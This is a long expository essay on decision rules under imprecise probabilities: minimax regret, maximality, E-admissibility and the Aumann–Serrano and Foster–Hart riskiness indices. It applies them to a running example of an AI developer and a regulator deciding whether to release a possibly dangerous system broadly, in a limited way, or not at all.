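Anderson and Zachary count eight axioms of Stoye's that together imply minimax regret. One is a form of independence that maximin choosers violate when they mix bets on Ellsberg's urn. Mixing every option half and half with the same third action halves all the regrets, so it never changes the choice of a person who minimises the largest regret. Unlike a maximin chooser, however, that person may change their choice when an option they would reject is added or removed.

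Another axiom, symmetry, requires all states to be treated alike. If each value of θ counts as a state, 0.25 is treated the same as 0.001, no matter how little evidence supports 0.25. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) relaxes this by multiplying the regret under each distribution by a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for less plausible distributions. It also uses a stricter benchmark, comparing the chooser with someone who knows which state is true instead of someone who knows only the probabilities. Without weights, that benchmark gives largest regrets of 25 for Broad, 14.75 for Limited and 9.99 for Hold in the AI example, so the developer should hold the system back. A developer therefore has to decide whether regret should count only its ignorance of θ, or also its ignorance of whether the system is dangerous.

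The axioms also imply that a new option can't change the choice among the others if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which people like a product more when a clearly inferior version appears beside it. This restriction doesn't apply to the release without safeguards, because that would be the best policy at θ = 0.001. A regulator that used minimax regret would therefore have to examine the options a developer rejects as carefully as the one it proposes, including whether the developer could carry them out.

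## The view that some policies cannot be ranked

The rules so far all pick a policy, even when the best policy depends on which probability in the range is used. A developer could instead discard only the policies that the evidence counts against, and accept that the evidence doesn't rank the others.

### Three ways to discard a policy

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares three rules of this kind. Interval dominance is the most lenient. It discards a policy g only if some alternative f does better at its worst than g does at its best:

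min over p in C of E_p(f) > max over p in C of E_p(g).

Maximality compares policies under one distribution at a time. It discards g if a single alternative f has a higher expected value under all of them:

E_p(f) > E_p(g) for every p in C.

E-admissibility, which Levi championed, keeps a policy f only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution:

for some p in C, E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every alternative g.

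Every E-admissible policy is maximal, because if a policy is best under some distribution, no rival can be better under every distribution. Interval dominance, in turn, never rules out a maximal policy.

In the running example, all three rules keep all three policies, because each policy is best in some part of the range for θ. The rules would discard at least one policy if the range were narrower. If it ended at 0.10, Limited would beat Hold throughout, and if it started at 0.08, Limited would beat Broad throughout. Narrowing the range can remove policies but never adds any. Troffaes counts this as an advantage over maximin expected value, which usually returns a single option even when the chooser knows nothing.

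Interval dominance sometimes keeps policies that nobody should choose. Suppose the developer could also make the broad release late, which lowers its value by 1, to 9 − 110θ. Releasing on time is better by 1 whatever θ is, so maximality discards the late release. Interval dominance keeps it because its interval of −18.5 to 8.89 overlaps the interval for releasing on time. The rule is still useful as a first screen when there are many options. With 100 options, it needs only the lowest and highest expected value of each, or 200 calculations, while maximality needs 9,900.

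### A compromise that is never best

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the developer can choose Broad, Hold or a half-measure, which is a small pilot. The pilot is worth 2 if there is no catastrophe. If the system is dangerous, the pilot leads to a catastrophe slightly less than a quarter of the time. Its expected value is 2 − 25θ.

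| θ | Broad | Half-measure | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −12 | −3 | 0 |

Broad beats the half-measure when θ is below about 0.094, and Hold beats it when θ is above 0.08. These ranges overlap, so at every value of θ at least one of the two policies beats the half-measure, which is therefore not E-admissible. The half-measure is still maximal, because neither policy beats it at every value of θ.

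Here minimax regret selects the half-measure, because its largest regret is 7.915, against 9.89 for Hold and 17.5 for Broad. Someone who wants to limit the damage from either mistake may therefore think that E-admissibility should not rule it out.

Troffaes uses lotteries to argue the other side. If the developer released broadly with probability 22% and otherwise held the system back, the expected value would be 2.2 − 24.2θ, which is higher than the half-measure's at every θ. Once such lotteries count as options, maximality discards the half-measure too, and the two rules always agree. Although a regulator would find it hard to defend drawing lots over a dangerous system, the lottery has a larger expected benefit than the half-measure and a lower probability of catastrophe, so someone who judges policies by expected value has no obvious reason to prefer the half-measure.

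The philosopher Andreas Mogensen nevertheless favours maximality on balance. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), he points out that E-admissibility can keep an option against each of two rivals separately but discard it when both are available, as happens to the half-measure. He also argues that E-admissibility forbids the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn, because no distribution makes both of them strictly better than their alternatives. This second argument is weaker, because E-admissibility permits options that tie for best, and the two bets in each pair tie if the urn holds equal numbers of black and yellow balls.

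### The case for leaving policies unranked

Savage's theory requires a person to be able to rank any two actions, a requirement economists call completeness. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, as quoted in *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012). *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) drops completeness from a later version of Savage's theory and keeps essentially all the other axioms. It proves that a person who obeys the remaining axioms has a set of distributions and prefers one action to another exactly when its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set, which is the comparison that maximality uses.

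The main argument for this approach is that the evidence doesn't support a complete ranking. Maximin expected value ranks Hold above Broad because it judges each policy by its lowest expected value, but the evidence doesn't rule out a θ of 0.05, at which Broad is better by 4.5. A developer that uses maximality can say which comparisons the evidence settles.

Two unranked policies are not equally good. If Broad and Hold were equally good, adding 0.1 to the value of Hold would make Hold better. In the running example, they remain unranked after this addition, because Broad is still better by 4.4 at θ = 0.05 and much worse at θ = 0.25.

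In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies this point to a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety research time to catch up. But it could also come too early for that research to be useful, or careful developers could obey it while careless ones carried on. Someone who has considered these possibilities may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to reduce or increase the risk of existential catastrophe, and may not think the two are equally likely either. Suppose an open letter for a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The new signatures are slight evidence in favour of a pause, which would be enough to decide the matter for someone who thought the two outcomes were equally likely, but DiGiovanni thinks it shouldn't be enough for someone who couldn't say how their likelihoods compare.

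Defenders of a single probability reply that this person could still make a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that a forced guess need not be what someone believes. Merging the distributions into one would also require weights that the evidence doesn't supply. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are partly arbitrary too, but considers a range less arbitrary than a single number.

### When almost everything is permissible

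This view describes the evidence well, but it may provide very little guidance. Mogensen's main example is a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The choice seems easy if the only aim is to do the most good.

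Mogensen's argument that it isn't easy has four steps:

- Saving lives has indirect effects, for instance on the size of the population. Studies disagree about whether lower child mortality ends up raising or lowering it, and either change could be good or bad.
- These effects continue into the distant future and could slightly change the probability of human extinction. So much is at stake in extinction that even a minute change could outweigh the lives saved directly.
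- The evidence on such changes is so poor that a reasonable probability set includes some distributions under which Make-A-Wish does more good.
- Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing the most good therefore need not prefer the malaria charity.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Mogensen admits he can't prove. There is no accepted theory of how wide a set of probabilities should be for a given body of evidence, so he relies on what he takes to be a widely shared intuition. He concludes that we lack a convincing decision theory that accounts for the depth of our uncertainty, gives due weight to the distant future and still supports the usual advice about charities. He doesn't recommend giving to Make-A-Wish.

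DiGiovanni responds that the goal may be at fault, since doing the most good for everyone, for all time, is so ambitious that it isn't surprising if the evidence seldom settles what to do. This response doesn't help with the running example, where the developer counts only the results of one release and maximality still permits all three policies.

DiGiovanni also suggests choosing among the remaining options on other moral grounds, which is more useful here. A regulator might think it worse to expose people to a danger they haven't agreed to than to withhold a benefit. It could then choose Hold without claiming that the evidence shows Hold to have the highest expected value. But a developer that believes in giving people access to new technology could choose Broad in the same way. Under maximality, neither can claim that the evidence favors its choice, so they would have to argue about values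 instead.

### The influence of extreme distributions

Critics also object that maximality wastes most of the information in the probability set. Suppose the probability q that a pause would reduce the risk is between 0.45 and 0.65, and a person can support a pause, oppose it or do neither. If reducing the risk is worth 1 and increasing it is worth −1, supporting a pause is worth 2q − 1, opposing it is worth 1 − 2q, and doing neither is worth 0.

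| q | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The argument begins with the correct observation that no option beats another at both ends of the range, so maximality permits all three.

The critics also say that only the two ends of the range matter, so the person might as well believe that q is either 0.45 or 0.65. This is also correct for maximality when expected values are linear in the probability, as they are here, but not for E-admissibility. In the running example, if the set contained only the θ values 0.001 and 0.25, Limited would never be best, so E-admissibility would discard it.

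They then point out that the range leans towards supporting a pause, since 0.65 is further from 0.5 than 0.45 is, and that maximality ignores this. Maximality does ignore the lean when the person chooses, but the lean affects which options remain as soon as new evidence arrives. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if a pause would help moves the range to between 0.55 and 0.74, which leaves supporting a pause as the only option. Equally strong evidence against a pause moves the range to between 0.35 and 0.55, and all three options remain.

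In their final step, the critics wrongly conclude that the person is in the same position as someone who thinks the odds are exactly even. A bonus of 0.01 for supporting a pause would settle the choice for someone with even odds, but not for someone with the range. In the running example, there is also no single probability to compare with, because no value of θ makes Broad, Limited and Hold equally good.

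A simpler and more damaging objection is that one extreme distribution can block any conclusion. If a hundred forecasters all put θ at or below 0.06, maximality permits only Broad, but if one more says 0.25, it permits every policy. Similarly, if all the forecasters put θ between 0.12 and 0.25, maximality permits only Hold, but Hold is no longer the only permitted policy if a single sceptic says 0.001. Under maximin expected value, that sceptic's estimate would not change the choice.

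Leaving out implausible forecasts would require a cutoff, but DiGiovanni accepts that the boundary of the set is vague. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* takes this vagueness as a sign that no sharp line separates plausible distributions from implausible ones. The essay concludes that unanimity can't be the only standard for judging that one action has better consequences than another.

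The developer can use the nested sets that Bradley proposed for insurers to report a partial result when the probabilities do not all support the same ranking. With the ranges used earlier, the developer could say that only Broad survives at low confidence (0.01 to 0.05), Broad and Limited survive at medium confidence (0.005 to 0.10), and all three survive at high confidence. A regulator learns much more from this than from the last result alone, but still has to decide how much confidence to require.

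### Permissible steps to a certain loss

Maximality can permit every step in a series of choices that is certain to leave a developer worse off. Suppose the developer releases its system broadly and then withdraws it. Maximality permits the withdrawal because Broad and Hold are unranked. Later the developer releases the system again, but the disruption has reduced the value of release by 1, to 9 − 110θ. Maximality permits this too, because that value is above zero for some values of θ in the range. The developer ends up 1 worse off than if it had never withdrawn the system, whatever θ is.

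Bewley prevents such losses with a second assumption, which he calls inertia, that a person keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. The developer would then never have withdrawn the system. Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

Under inertia, a regulator would hold a system back if it reviewed the system before release, but would leave it in use if the review came after a broad release, even with the same evidence. A developer that expected regulators to reason this way would have an incentive to release before review.

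Inertia also fails to solve a related problem from Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010). In Mogensen's account, a person knows they will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A pays $15 if some statement is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But suppose the person's probability for the statement ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits the person to refuse each one. If they apply inertia to one bet at a time, they must refuse both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities.

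Mogensen notes that E-admissibility has the same difficulty. However, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* reports that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld preferred E-admissibility to maximin for sequences of decisions.

The usual response is to apply maximality to whole plans. Refusing both bets is worth $5 less than accepting both under every distribution, so maximality rules out refusing both. Someone who has refused Bet A must then accept Bet B, even though they could have refused Bet B if it had been the only offer. As Mogensen points out, this means giving up the principle that a sequence of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. Giving up that principle seems reasonable for a single developer that remembers its past choices, but harder to accept for an agency whose offices decide separately.

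### Choosing among the policies that remain

If too many policies survive, the developer can ask for a shortlist. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, let the decision-maker set the largest number of options they are willing to consider, k. In one version of their rule, an imaginary opponent picks any option left off the shortlist S, and the decision-maker responds with the option on the list that limits the possible loss most. The best shortlist has the smallest value of

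max over g not in S of [min over f in S of (max over p in C of (E_p(g) − E_p(f)))].

For the three AI policies and a k of 2, the results are as follows.

| Shortlist | Left out | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited and Hold | Broad | 3.943 |
| Broad and Hold | Limited | 5.947 |
| Broad and Limited | Hold | 7.25 |

The shortlist should therefore contain Limited and Hold. Broad is left out because Limited never does much worse than it, whereas no other policy comes that close to Hold when θ is high. If k is 1, the rule gives the same answer as minimax regret, which is Limited. A longer shortlist doesn't always contain the shorter one. In one of Nakharutai and colleagues' examples, the best single option isn't part of the best pair.

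Another approach is to treat the distributions as voters. If each one votes for the policy with the highest expected value, similar policies split the vote, so a developer could make Hold less likely to win by proposing several versions of it. Approval voting avoids this because each voter can approve any number of policies.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) uses approval voting to make sense of robust satisficing, a principle popular among engineers and policy analysts. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso 2011) describes robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then looking for the option that achieves that outcome in the widest set of circumstances.

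Mogensen and Thorstad focus on a method from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which uses computers to simulate policies in many possible futures. In a 2000 study, RAND researchers David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They tested each option under 1,611 sets of assumptions and looked for one with low regret across them. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone under some conditions, such as when people's preferences varied and they learned about new technologies by adopting them.

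Mogensen and Thorstad raise two doubts about the principle. First, they ask why anybody should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the policy that does best across the possibilities, which they try to answer with the comparison to approval voting. Second, measuring how wide a set of circumstances is may amount to assigning probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. They think this second doubt may be answerable.

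The running example suggests that it is serious. Suppose a policy is good enough at a given θ if its regret there is within some tolerance. The table shows the share of the range of θ in which each policy is good enough, measured first on a linear scale and then on a logarithmic one.

| Tolerance | Linear: Broad, Limited, Hold | Winner | Logarithmic: Broad, Limited, Hold | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
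| 1 | 35%, 32%, 63% | Hold | 81%, 17%, 18% | Broad |
| 4 | 51%, 75%, 78% | Hold | 88%, 95%, 28% | Limited |
| 5 | 54%, 83%, 82% | Limited | 89%, 97%, 31% | Limited |

With a tolerance of 1, the choice of scale determines whether the developer releases broadly or not at all, as it did for a developer that spread even weights over the range. The choice of scale no longer matters at a tolerance of 5, but someone has to justify that number. Limited's largest regret is 7.25, so at that tolerance it is good enough at every θ in the range, and width doesn't need to be measured. No other policy is good enough everywhere at so low a tolerance. A developer that requires a policy to be good enough under every distribution, and sets the tolerance as low as it can, is therefore using minimax regret again.

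## The view that policies should be ranked by an index of riskiness

A developer and a regulator that disagree about how cautious to be might still agree about which policy is riskier. An index of riskiness is a number meant to measure how risky a policy is, independently of anyone's attitude to risk. The regulator could then cap the riskiness of a release and let the developer choose among the policies below the cap.

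Familiar statistics can be absurd measures of riskiness. Aumann and Serrano (2007), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, describe a gamble that loses $1 with a probability of 2% and otherwise gains $1. Raising half of the gains to $2 never lowers the payoff, but it increases the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean from 0.29 to 0.42. Investors use a related ratio to judge portfolios.

### The Aumann–Serrano index

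Robert Aumann, who had questioned whether a rational person must be able to rank every pair of actions, and the economist Roberto Serrano wanted an index that ranks every pair of gambles. They define a gamble as a list of gains and losses, measured from the status quo, that has a positive expected value and at least one possible loss. Their index has to satisfy two axioms:

- If the more risk-averse of two people accepts the riskier of two gambles, the less risk-averse person accepts the less risky one. They call this duality.
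- Multiplying every gain and loss by a positive number multiplies the riskiness by the same number. This is homogeneity.

Duality is a weaker condition than it seems, because "more risk-averse" is defined strictly. Ann is more risk-averse than Bob only if Bob, at every level of wealth, accepts every gamble that Ann would accept at some level of wealth, and the reverse isn't true.

Aumann and Serrano prove that only one index satisfies both axioms, apart from the choice of unit. The riskiness of a gamble g is the positive number R that solves

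E[exp(−g/R)] = 1.

If the developer knows that θ is 0.05, the equation for Broad is

0.95 × exp(−10/R) + 0.05 × exp(100/R) = 1,

which gives an R of about 93. The same calculation for Limited, with a 2.5% chance of losing 100 and a gain of 6 otherwise, gives about 69. Losses affect the result much more than gains do, because the exponential grows quickly when g is negative.

R also corresponds to a level of risk aversion. Economists describe people whose willingness to take a gamble doesn't depend on their wealth with the utility function −exp(−αx), where α measures their risk aversion. Such a person is indifferent to a gamble when α equals 1/R, refuses it when α is higher, and accepts it when α is lower. At θ = 0.05, people with an α between 1/93 and 1/69 would accept a limited release and refuse a broad one.

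Aumann and Serrano give benchmarks for interpreting the index. A gamble has a riskiness of about $1 if it loses $1 with a probability of 1/e, or about 37%, and otherwise brings a very large gain. A coin toss that wins $105 or loses $100 has a riskiness of $2,100. Someone who declines to pay $100 to insure a rental car against a one-in-a-thousand loss of $20,000 accepts a gamble with a riskiness of $7,491.

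### The Foster–Hart measure

Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, ask how much wealth a person needs before a gamble is safe to accept. Their answer is the number R, larger than the biggest possible loss, that solves

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0.

At θ = 0.05, R is about 134 for Broad and 116 for Limited.

The logarithm appears because repeated gains and losses multiply. Suppose someone with a reserve of 134 takes the Broad gamble repeatedly, scaling the stakes in proportion to their reserve. Each success multiplies the reserve by 1.074 and each catastrophe multiplies it by 0.256. In a typical run of 20 gambles, 19 successes together multiply the reserve by 3.9, and one catastrophe cancels that gain. With a smaller reserve relative to the stakes, the losses outweigh the gains in the long run. Someone who accepts a gamble only when their reserve is above the gamble's R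 will almost surely avoid bankruptcy, however long they play and however the gambles on offer vary.

The Aumann–Serrano index also bounds the probability of ruin. Schreiber (2012), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, notes that insurance mathematicians already knew its reciprocal as the "adjustment coefficient". If an insurer takes the same gamble repeatedly at fixed stakes, the probability that it ever loses a reserve of w is at most exp(−w/R). A reserve of 426 would be enough to keep that probability below 1% for Broad at θ = 0.05, and 319 would be enough for Limited.

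### Rejection by many decision-makers

Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, gives a reason to call the two formulas objective despite their very different origins. Both follow from the principle that the riskier gamble is the one that risk-averse people reject more.

In its unqualified form, that principle leaves many gambles unranked. In one of Hart's examples, a small bet has equal chances of winning 20 and losing 10, and a large bet has a 2/3 chance of winning 50 and a 1/3 chance of losing 20. One risk-averse person with a wealth of 21 accepts the small bet and rejects the large one. Another, with a different utility function and a wealth of 39, does the opposite.

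Hart therefore counts only wholesale rejections. He considers people who satisfy three conditions. They don't start rejecting a gamble when they become richer. They don't start accepting a gamble when their wealth and the stakes grow in the same proportion. For every gamble, there is some level of wealth at which they reject it.

Wholesale rejection can be defined as one person rejecting a gamble at every level of wealth. A person's risk aversion falls towards some minimum as they get richer, and they reject a gamble at every level of wealth only if that minimum is at least 1/R, where R is the gamble's Aumann–Serrano index. Anyone who always rejects a gamble with a lower index therefore also always rejects one with a higher index. The resulting order matches the Aumann–Serrano index exactly and ranks every pair of gambles.

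The other way is to fix the level of wealth and require everybody who meets Hart's conditions to reject the gamble. The least cautious of these people have logarithmic utility. Everybody therefore rejects the gamble exactly when those least cautious people do, which is when wealth is no higher than the Foster–Hart measure.

The two orders conflict on Hart's pair of bets. The Aumann–Serrano index is 20.8 for the small bet and 19.1 for the large one, but the Foster–Hart measure is 20 for the small bet and 22.1 for the large one. A regulator that wanted an objective ranking would still have to choose between the two orders. In the AI example, both rank Limited as less risky at θ = 0.05.

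### From one gamble to a set

Both measures require known probabilities, and Hart suggested extending the approach to cases where they are unknown. In *Riskiness for sets of gambles*, Michaeli (2014) does this by applying the same wholesale rejection criteria to models of decision under uncertainty. This gives a complete ranking of sets of gambles that extends both measures. A policy with an imprecise probability of catastrophe is such a set, with one gamble for each θ in the range.

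How the riskiness of a set relates to that of its members depends on how people deal with ambiguity. People who use maximin expected utility reject a set if they would reject any one of its members. Suppose one of them rejects a finite set at every level of wealth. Hart's people never start rejecting a gamble because they have become richer, so that person must reject some single member at every level of wealth. The set is therefore exactly as risky as its riskiest member on the Aumann–Serrano index. The same holds for the Foster–Hart measure, because if people with logarithmic utility reject a member, everybody else does too.

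The result is the same for people who follow Bewley's inertia rule, which is to leave the status quo only for something better under every distribution. For people who look only at the best distribution, a set of distributions is as risky as its least risky member. Putting weights on the distributions turns the set into a single compound gamble, and Aumann and Serrano prove that the riskiness of a compound of two gambles lies between the riskiness of its parts.

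Suppose the evidence limits θ to between 0.001 and 0.05.

| Measure | Policy | At θ = 0.001 | At θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Serrano | Broad | 16 | 93 |
| Aumann–Serrano | Limited | 15 | 69 |
| Foster–Hart | Broad | 100 | 134 |
| Foster–Hart | Limited | 100 | 116 |

Finding the riskiest member requires no theorem in this example, because a higher θ is worse for everyone. A maximin chooser assigns the values in the last column. With even weights on the two ends, or a pessimism weight of 1/2, the Aumann–Serrano index would be 47 for Broad and 41 for Limited. Limited is less risky on that index whatever the attitude to ambiguity, but the size of the gap depends heavily on that attitude. The Foster–Hart measure barely distinguishes the policies at the low end. It can't fall below the largest possible loss, which is 100 for both, and at θ = 0.001 it exceeds 100 by too little for an ordinary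 calculator to show.

Maximin expected value ranks the policies differently. With θ no higher than 0.05, it puts Broad first. *Set risk measures* (2024) assigns risk numbers directly to sets of random variables. One of its examples uses the highest expected loss, which would also make Broad the less risky policy. Under that definition, a larger expected benefit can offset a larger chance of catastrophe, whereas benefits have much less influence on the Aumann–Serrano index.

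### When estimates disagree widely

At the top of the full range, where θ is 0.25, both releases have a negative expected value, so neither counts as a gamble in Aumann and Serrano's sense, and neither equation has a finite positive solution. Aumann and Serrano suggest setting the riskiness to infinity in such cases, since no risk-averse person would accept a negative expected value. The table shows how their index changes as θ rises toward 0.25.

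| θ | Broad | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.0158 | 36 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 93 | 69 |
| 0.09 | about 5,000 | 227 |
| 0.10 | Infinite | about 410 |
| 0.25 | Infinite | Infinite |

An infinite index means only that a policy's expected value is zero or negative, not that the harm is unlimited or that catastrophe is likely. Broad's index becomes infinite when θ reaches 1/11, or about 0.091, and climbs steeply just before that. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.09 for θ are fairly close by the standards of this subject, but the resulting indices for Broad differ by a factor of more than 50.

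For a maximin chooser, the index of the whole set is infinite for both releases, so it can no longer separate them, even though Limited halves the chance of catastrophe and does no worse at any θ in the table. A sceptic would report a riskiness of about 16 for a broad release and a worried forecaster would report infinity, and no average of the two is useful. A regulator would learn more from the whole table than from the index of the whole set.

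*A General Index of Inherent Risk*, by Schnytzer and Westreich, extends the Aumann–Serrano index to gambles with a negative expected value, so that it also covers people who enjoy risk. The original equation suggests why this is possible. At θ = 0.25 it has no positive solution for α, but it has a negative one, which describes someone who likes risk just enough to be indifferent between accepting and refusing the gamble. That α is about −0.027 for Broad and −0.019 for Limited, so accepting Broad takes a greater fondness for risk. The comparison could help a regulator that had to allow one of the two releases. If Hold is available, ranking them has little practical value, because every risk-averse person would refuse both.

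Hart's work also supports a simpler comparison that doesn't need an index. Suppose the developer tossed a fair coin, released the system broadly on heads and held it back on tails. The probability of catastrophe would be θ/2, the same as for Limited. Without a catastrophe, the coin toss would bring either 10 or 0, which averages less than 5, while Limited would bring a certain 6. Anyone averse to risk therefore prefers Limited to the coin toss. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers Broad to Hold must also prefer the coin toss to Hold, since it gives a half chance of Broad and otherwise the same result as Hold. So every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility and would accept a broad release would also accept a limited one.

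Hart calls this relation acceptance dominance and proves that it holds between two gambles exactly when such a comparison can be made with a suitably weighted coin in place of the fair one. Many pairs of gambles fail this test, but in the AI example Limited passes it at every θ above zero. The sceptic and the worried forecaster can therefore agree that Limited is the less risky release, even though they disagree about how risky it is.

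### Riskiness and merit

Agreement about riskiness doesn't settle which policy the developer should choose. If the developer always took the least risky policy, it would always choose Hold, even if a release could cure most diseases and had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. (Aumann and Serrano leave the index undefined for a gamble that always pays zero, but they set it to zero for any gamble that can gain and can't lose.)

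Aumann and Serrano didn't intend their index of riskiness to be used to rank policies, and they stress that a less risky gamble isn't always more desirable. Their example compares two gambles with an expected value of 1. The first wins 5 or loses 3 with equal probability, and has a riskiness of 7.7. The second wins 15 with a probability of 1/8 and otherwise loses 1, and has a riskiness of 9.2. Someone who dislikes large losses enough prefers the second, riskier gamble because it can lose only 1.

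They propose a ceiling instead. A pension fund, for example, could be barred from investments above a stated level of riskiness but free to choose among the rest. Suppose a regulator applies this to AI releases when θ is at most 0.05, using the index value at the riskiest end of that range. A ceiling of 100 on the Aumann–Serrano index permits both releases, 80 permits only Limited, and 50 permits neither. A developer that takes the permitted policy with the highest expected value would then choose Broad, Limited and Hold respectively.

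The choice of ceiling is therefore as important as the choice of a pessimism weight was under Hurwicz's rule. Defenders can reply that a regulator could compare the ceiling with the index for dams or chemical plants it already licenses. Aumann and Serrano similarly point out that insurance contracts and other everyday decisions reveal what riskiness people accept. The regulator's comparison would require a common scale of value, and the losses from a dam are far smaller than those from a global catastrophe. Since doubling the stakes doubles the index, a ceiling taken from smaller projects could rule out almost any large one.

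Screening by a ceiling and then maximising expected value can also lead to a choice that conflicts with the attitude to risk behind the ceiling. A ceiling of 100 matches the attitude of someone with an α of 1/100, who accepts exactly the gambles whose index is below 100. At θ = 0.05 that person would accept either release over Hold, but they would value Limited as much as a certain benefit of 1.39 and Broad as much as a certain benefit of only 0.45. A developer that screens by this ceiling and then maximises expected value would choose Broad. To respect the attitude behind the ceiling, the developer would have to use that person's utility function for the final choice as well, and then it could skip the index and maximise expected utility from the start.

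The case for an index is stronger when different people do the screening and the choosing. A regulator may not know what benefits a developer expects, or may not trust the developer's account of them. A ceiling on the index limits the damage from a wrong choice but leaves the choice to the developer. The index still takes gains into account, but exaggerating them has a limited effect. If the developer doubled Broad's claimed benefit from 10 to 20, the policy's expected value at θ = 0.05 would rise from 4.5 to 14. Its index would fall from 93 to about 51, so a ceiling of 50 would still rule it out.

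Even so, the index ignores how likely a gamble is to be taken. If somebody takes a gamble with a probability of 1% and otherwise does nothing, the riskiness is the same as if they took it for certain. Aumann and Serrano defend this on the ground that anyone who maximises expected utility accepts the diluted gamble exactly when they accept the original. But a lottery that released the system broadly one time in a hundred, and otherwise did nothing, would have the same index as Broad, 93, with a hundredth of its chance of catastrophe. The index is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of catastrophe when a regulator has a legal duty to keep that probability below some level.

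### Catastrophes that end the game

The Foster–Hart measure gets its meaning from a long series of gambles, and a catastrophe that destroys civilisation ends the series. Suppose the loss of 100 in the example is everything society has. The Foster–Hart measure of any release with a possible loss of 100 is above 100, so society's reserve is too small whether θ is 0.25 or one in a trillion. The rule then forbids every release that could cause a catastrophe, as plain maximin does.

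Hart's derivation answers part of this objection, because it concerns single decisions rather than repeated ones. But Hart keeps the assumption that causes the trouble by requiring everyone to reject each gamble at some level of wealth. He shows that, for the people he considers, this implies that utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Such people won't accept any chance of losing everything, however small, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms exclude them. Without this requirement, the gambles that everybody rejects at a given level of wealth are the ones that could lose all of it. The order then depends only on the largest possible loss, and Broad and Limited tie.

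These issues are less of a problem for the Aumann–Serrano index. Hart notes that its derivation requires only that people don't start rejecting gambles as they become richer, so utility can be finite at zero wealth. The index can also be used when a catastrophe would prevent further gambles. Suppose a developer plans to release ten systems in sequence, each with an independent 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −100 and a benefit of 10 otherwise, and that the first catastrophe ends the programme. The whole programme has a riskiness of 93, the same as a single release.

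That result won't reassure everybody, because the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the programme is 40%, against 5% for one release. The index stays the same because the expected benefits grow too, and the two effects cancel for a person who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting each release. Aumann and Serrano present a similar property as an advantage for pension funds, which can control the riskiness of a portfolio of independent investments by checking each one separately. A fund can weigh a loss on one investment against gains on the others. But the index can't settle the moral question of whether society can treat benefits from the first nine systems as compensation for a catastrophe with the tenth.

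Society could recover from many serious AI accidents, and the idea of a reserve makes sense for those. If society or an insurer had a reserve of 125 and θ were at most 0.05, the Foster–Hart rule would allow a limited release, which requires a reserve of 116, and forbid a broad one, which requires 134.

Schreiber's work suggests a further refinement for losses of this kind. The Aumann–Serrano index treats gains and losses as fixed amounts, but the returns on many investments are proportional to what the investor puts in. Schreiber adapts the two axioms to such returns and obtains an index of relative riskiness, the number S that solves

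E[r^(−1/S)] = 1,

where r is the factor by which wealth changes. Squaring r, which is what happens when an investor earns the same return twice in a row, doubles S.

Absolute and relative riskiness can rank the same two investments differently. The relative index S is finite only if r has a geometric mean above 1, which for a gamble taken at a given level of wealth requires wealth above the Foster–Hart measure. At a wealth of 21, relative riskiness is finite for Hart's small bet and infinite for his large bet, although the large bet has the lower Aumann–Serrano index. If the benefits and harms of AI grow with the size of the economy, the relative index seems the better choice. But it has the same problem with extinction as the Foster–Hart measure, because any chance of a zero factor, however small, makes the geometric mean zero.

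### Losses of uncertain size

The example has a single possible loss of 100, but real accidents vary in severity, and analysts often model it with a continuous distribution. Riedel and Hellmann (2018), in *The Foster–Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles*, found that the Foster–Hart equation may then have no solution even when the expected value is positive. Their example is a gamble equally likely to pay any amount between −$100 and $200. At R = $100, the largest possible loss, the expected logarithm is log 3 − 1, or about 0.099. Any larger R also makes it positive, and a smaller R would require the logarithm of a negative number.

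An infinite riskiness would be implausible, since even a billionaire would have to refuse the gamble. Riedel and Hellmann replace the continuous gamble with a series of gambles with finer and finer grids of possible payments. Each of these gambles has an ordinary Foster–Hart measure, and the measures converge to $100. Riedel and Hellmann therefore set the riskiness to the largest possible loss whenever the equation has no solution, and prove that people who follow the extended rule still avoid bankruptcy.

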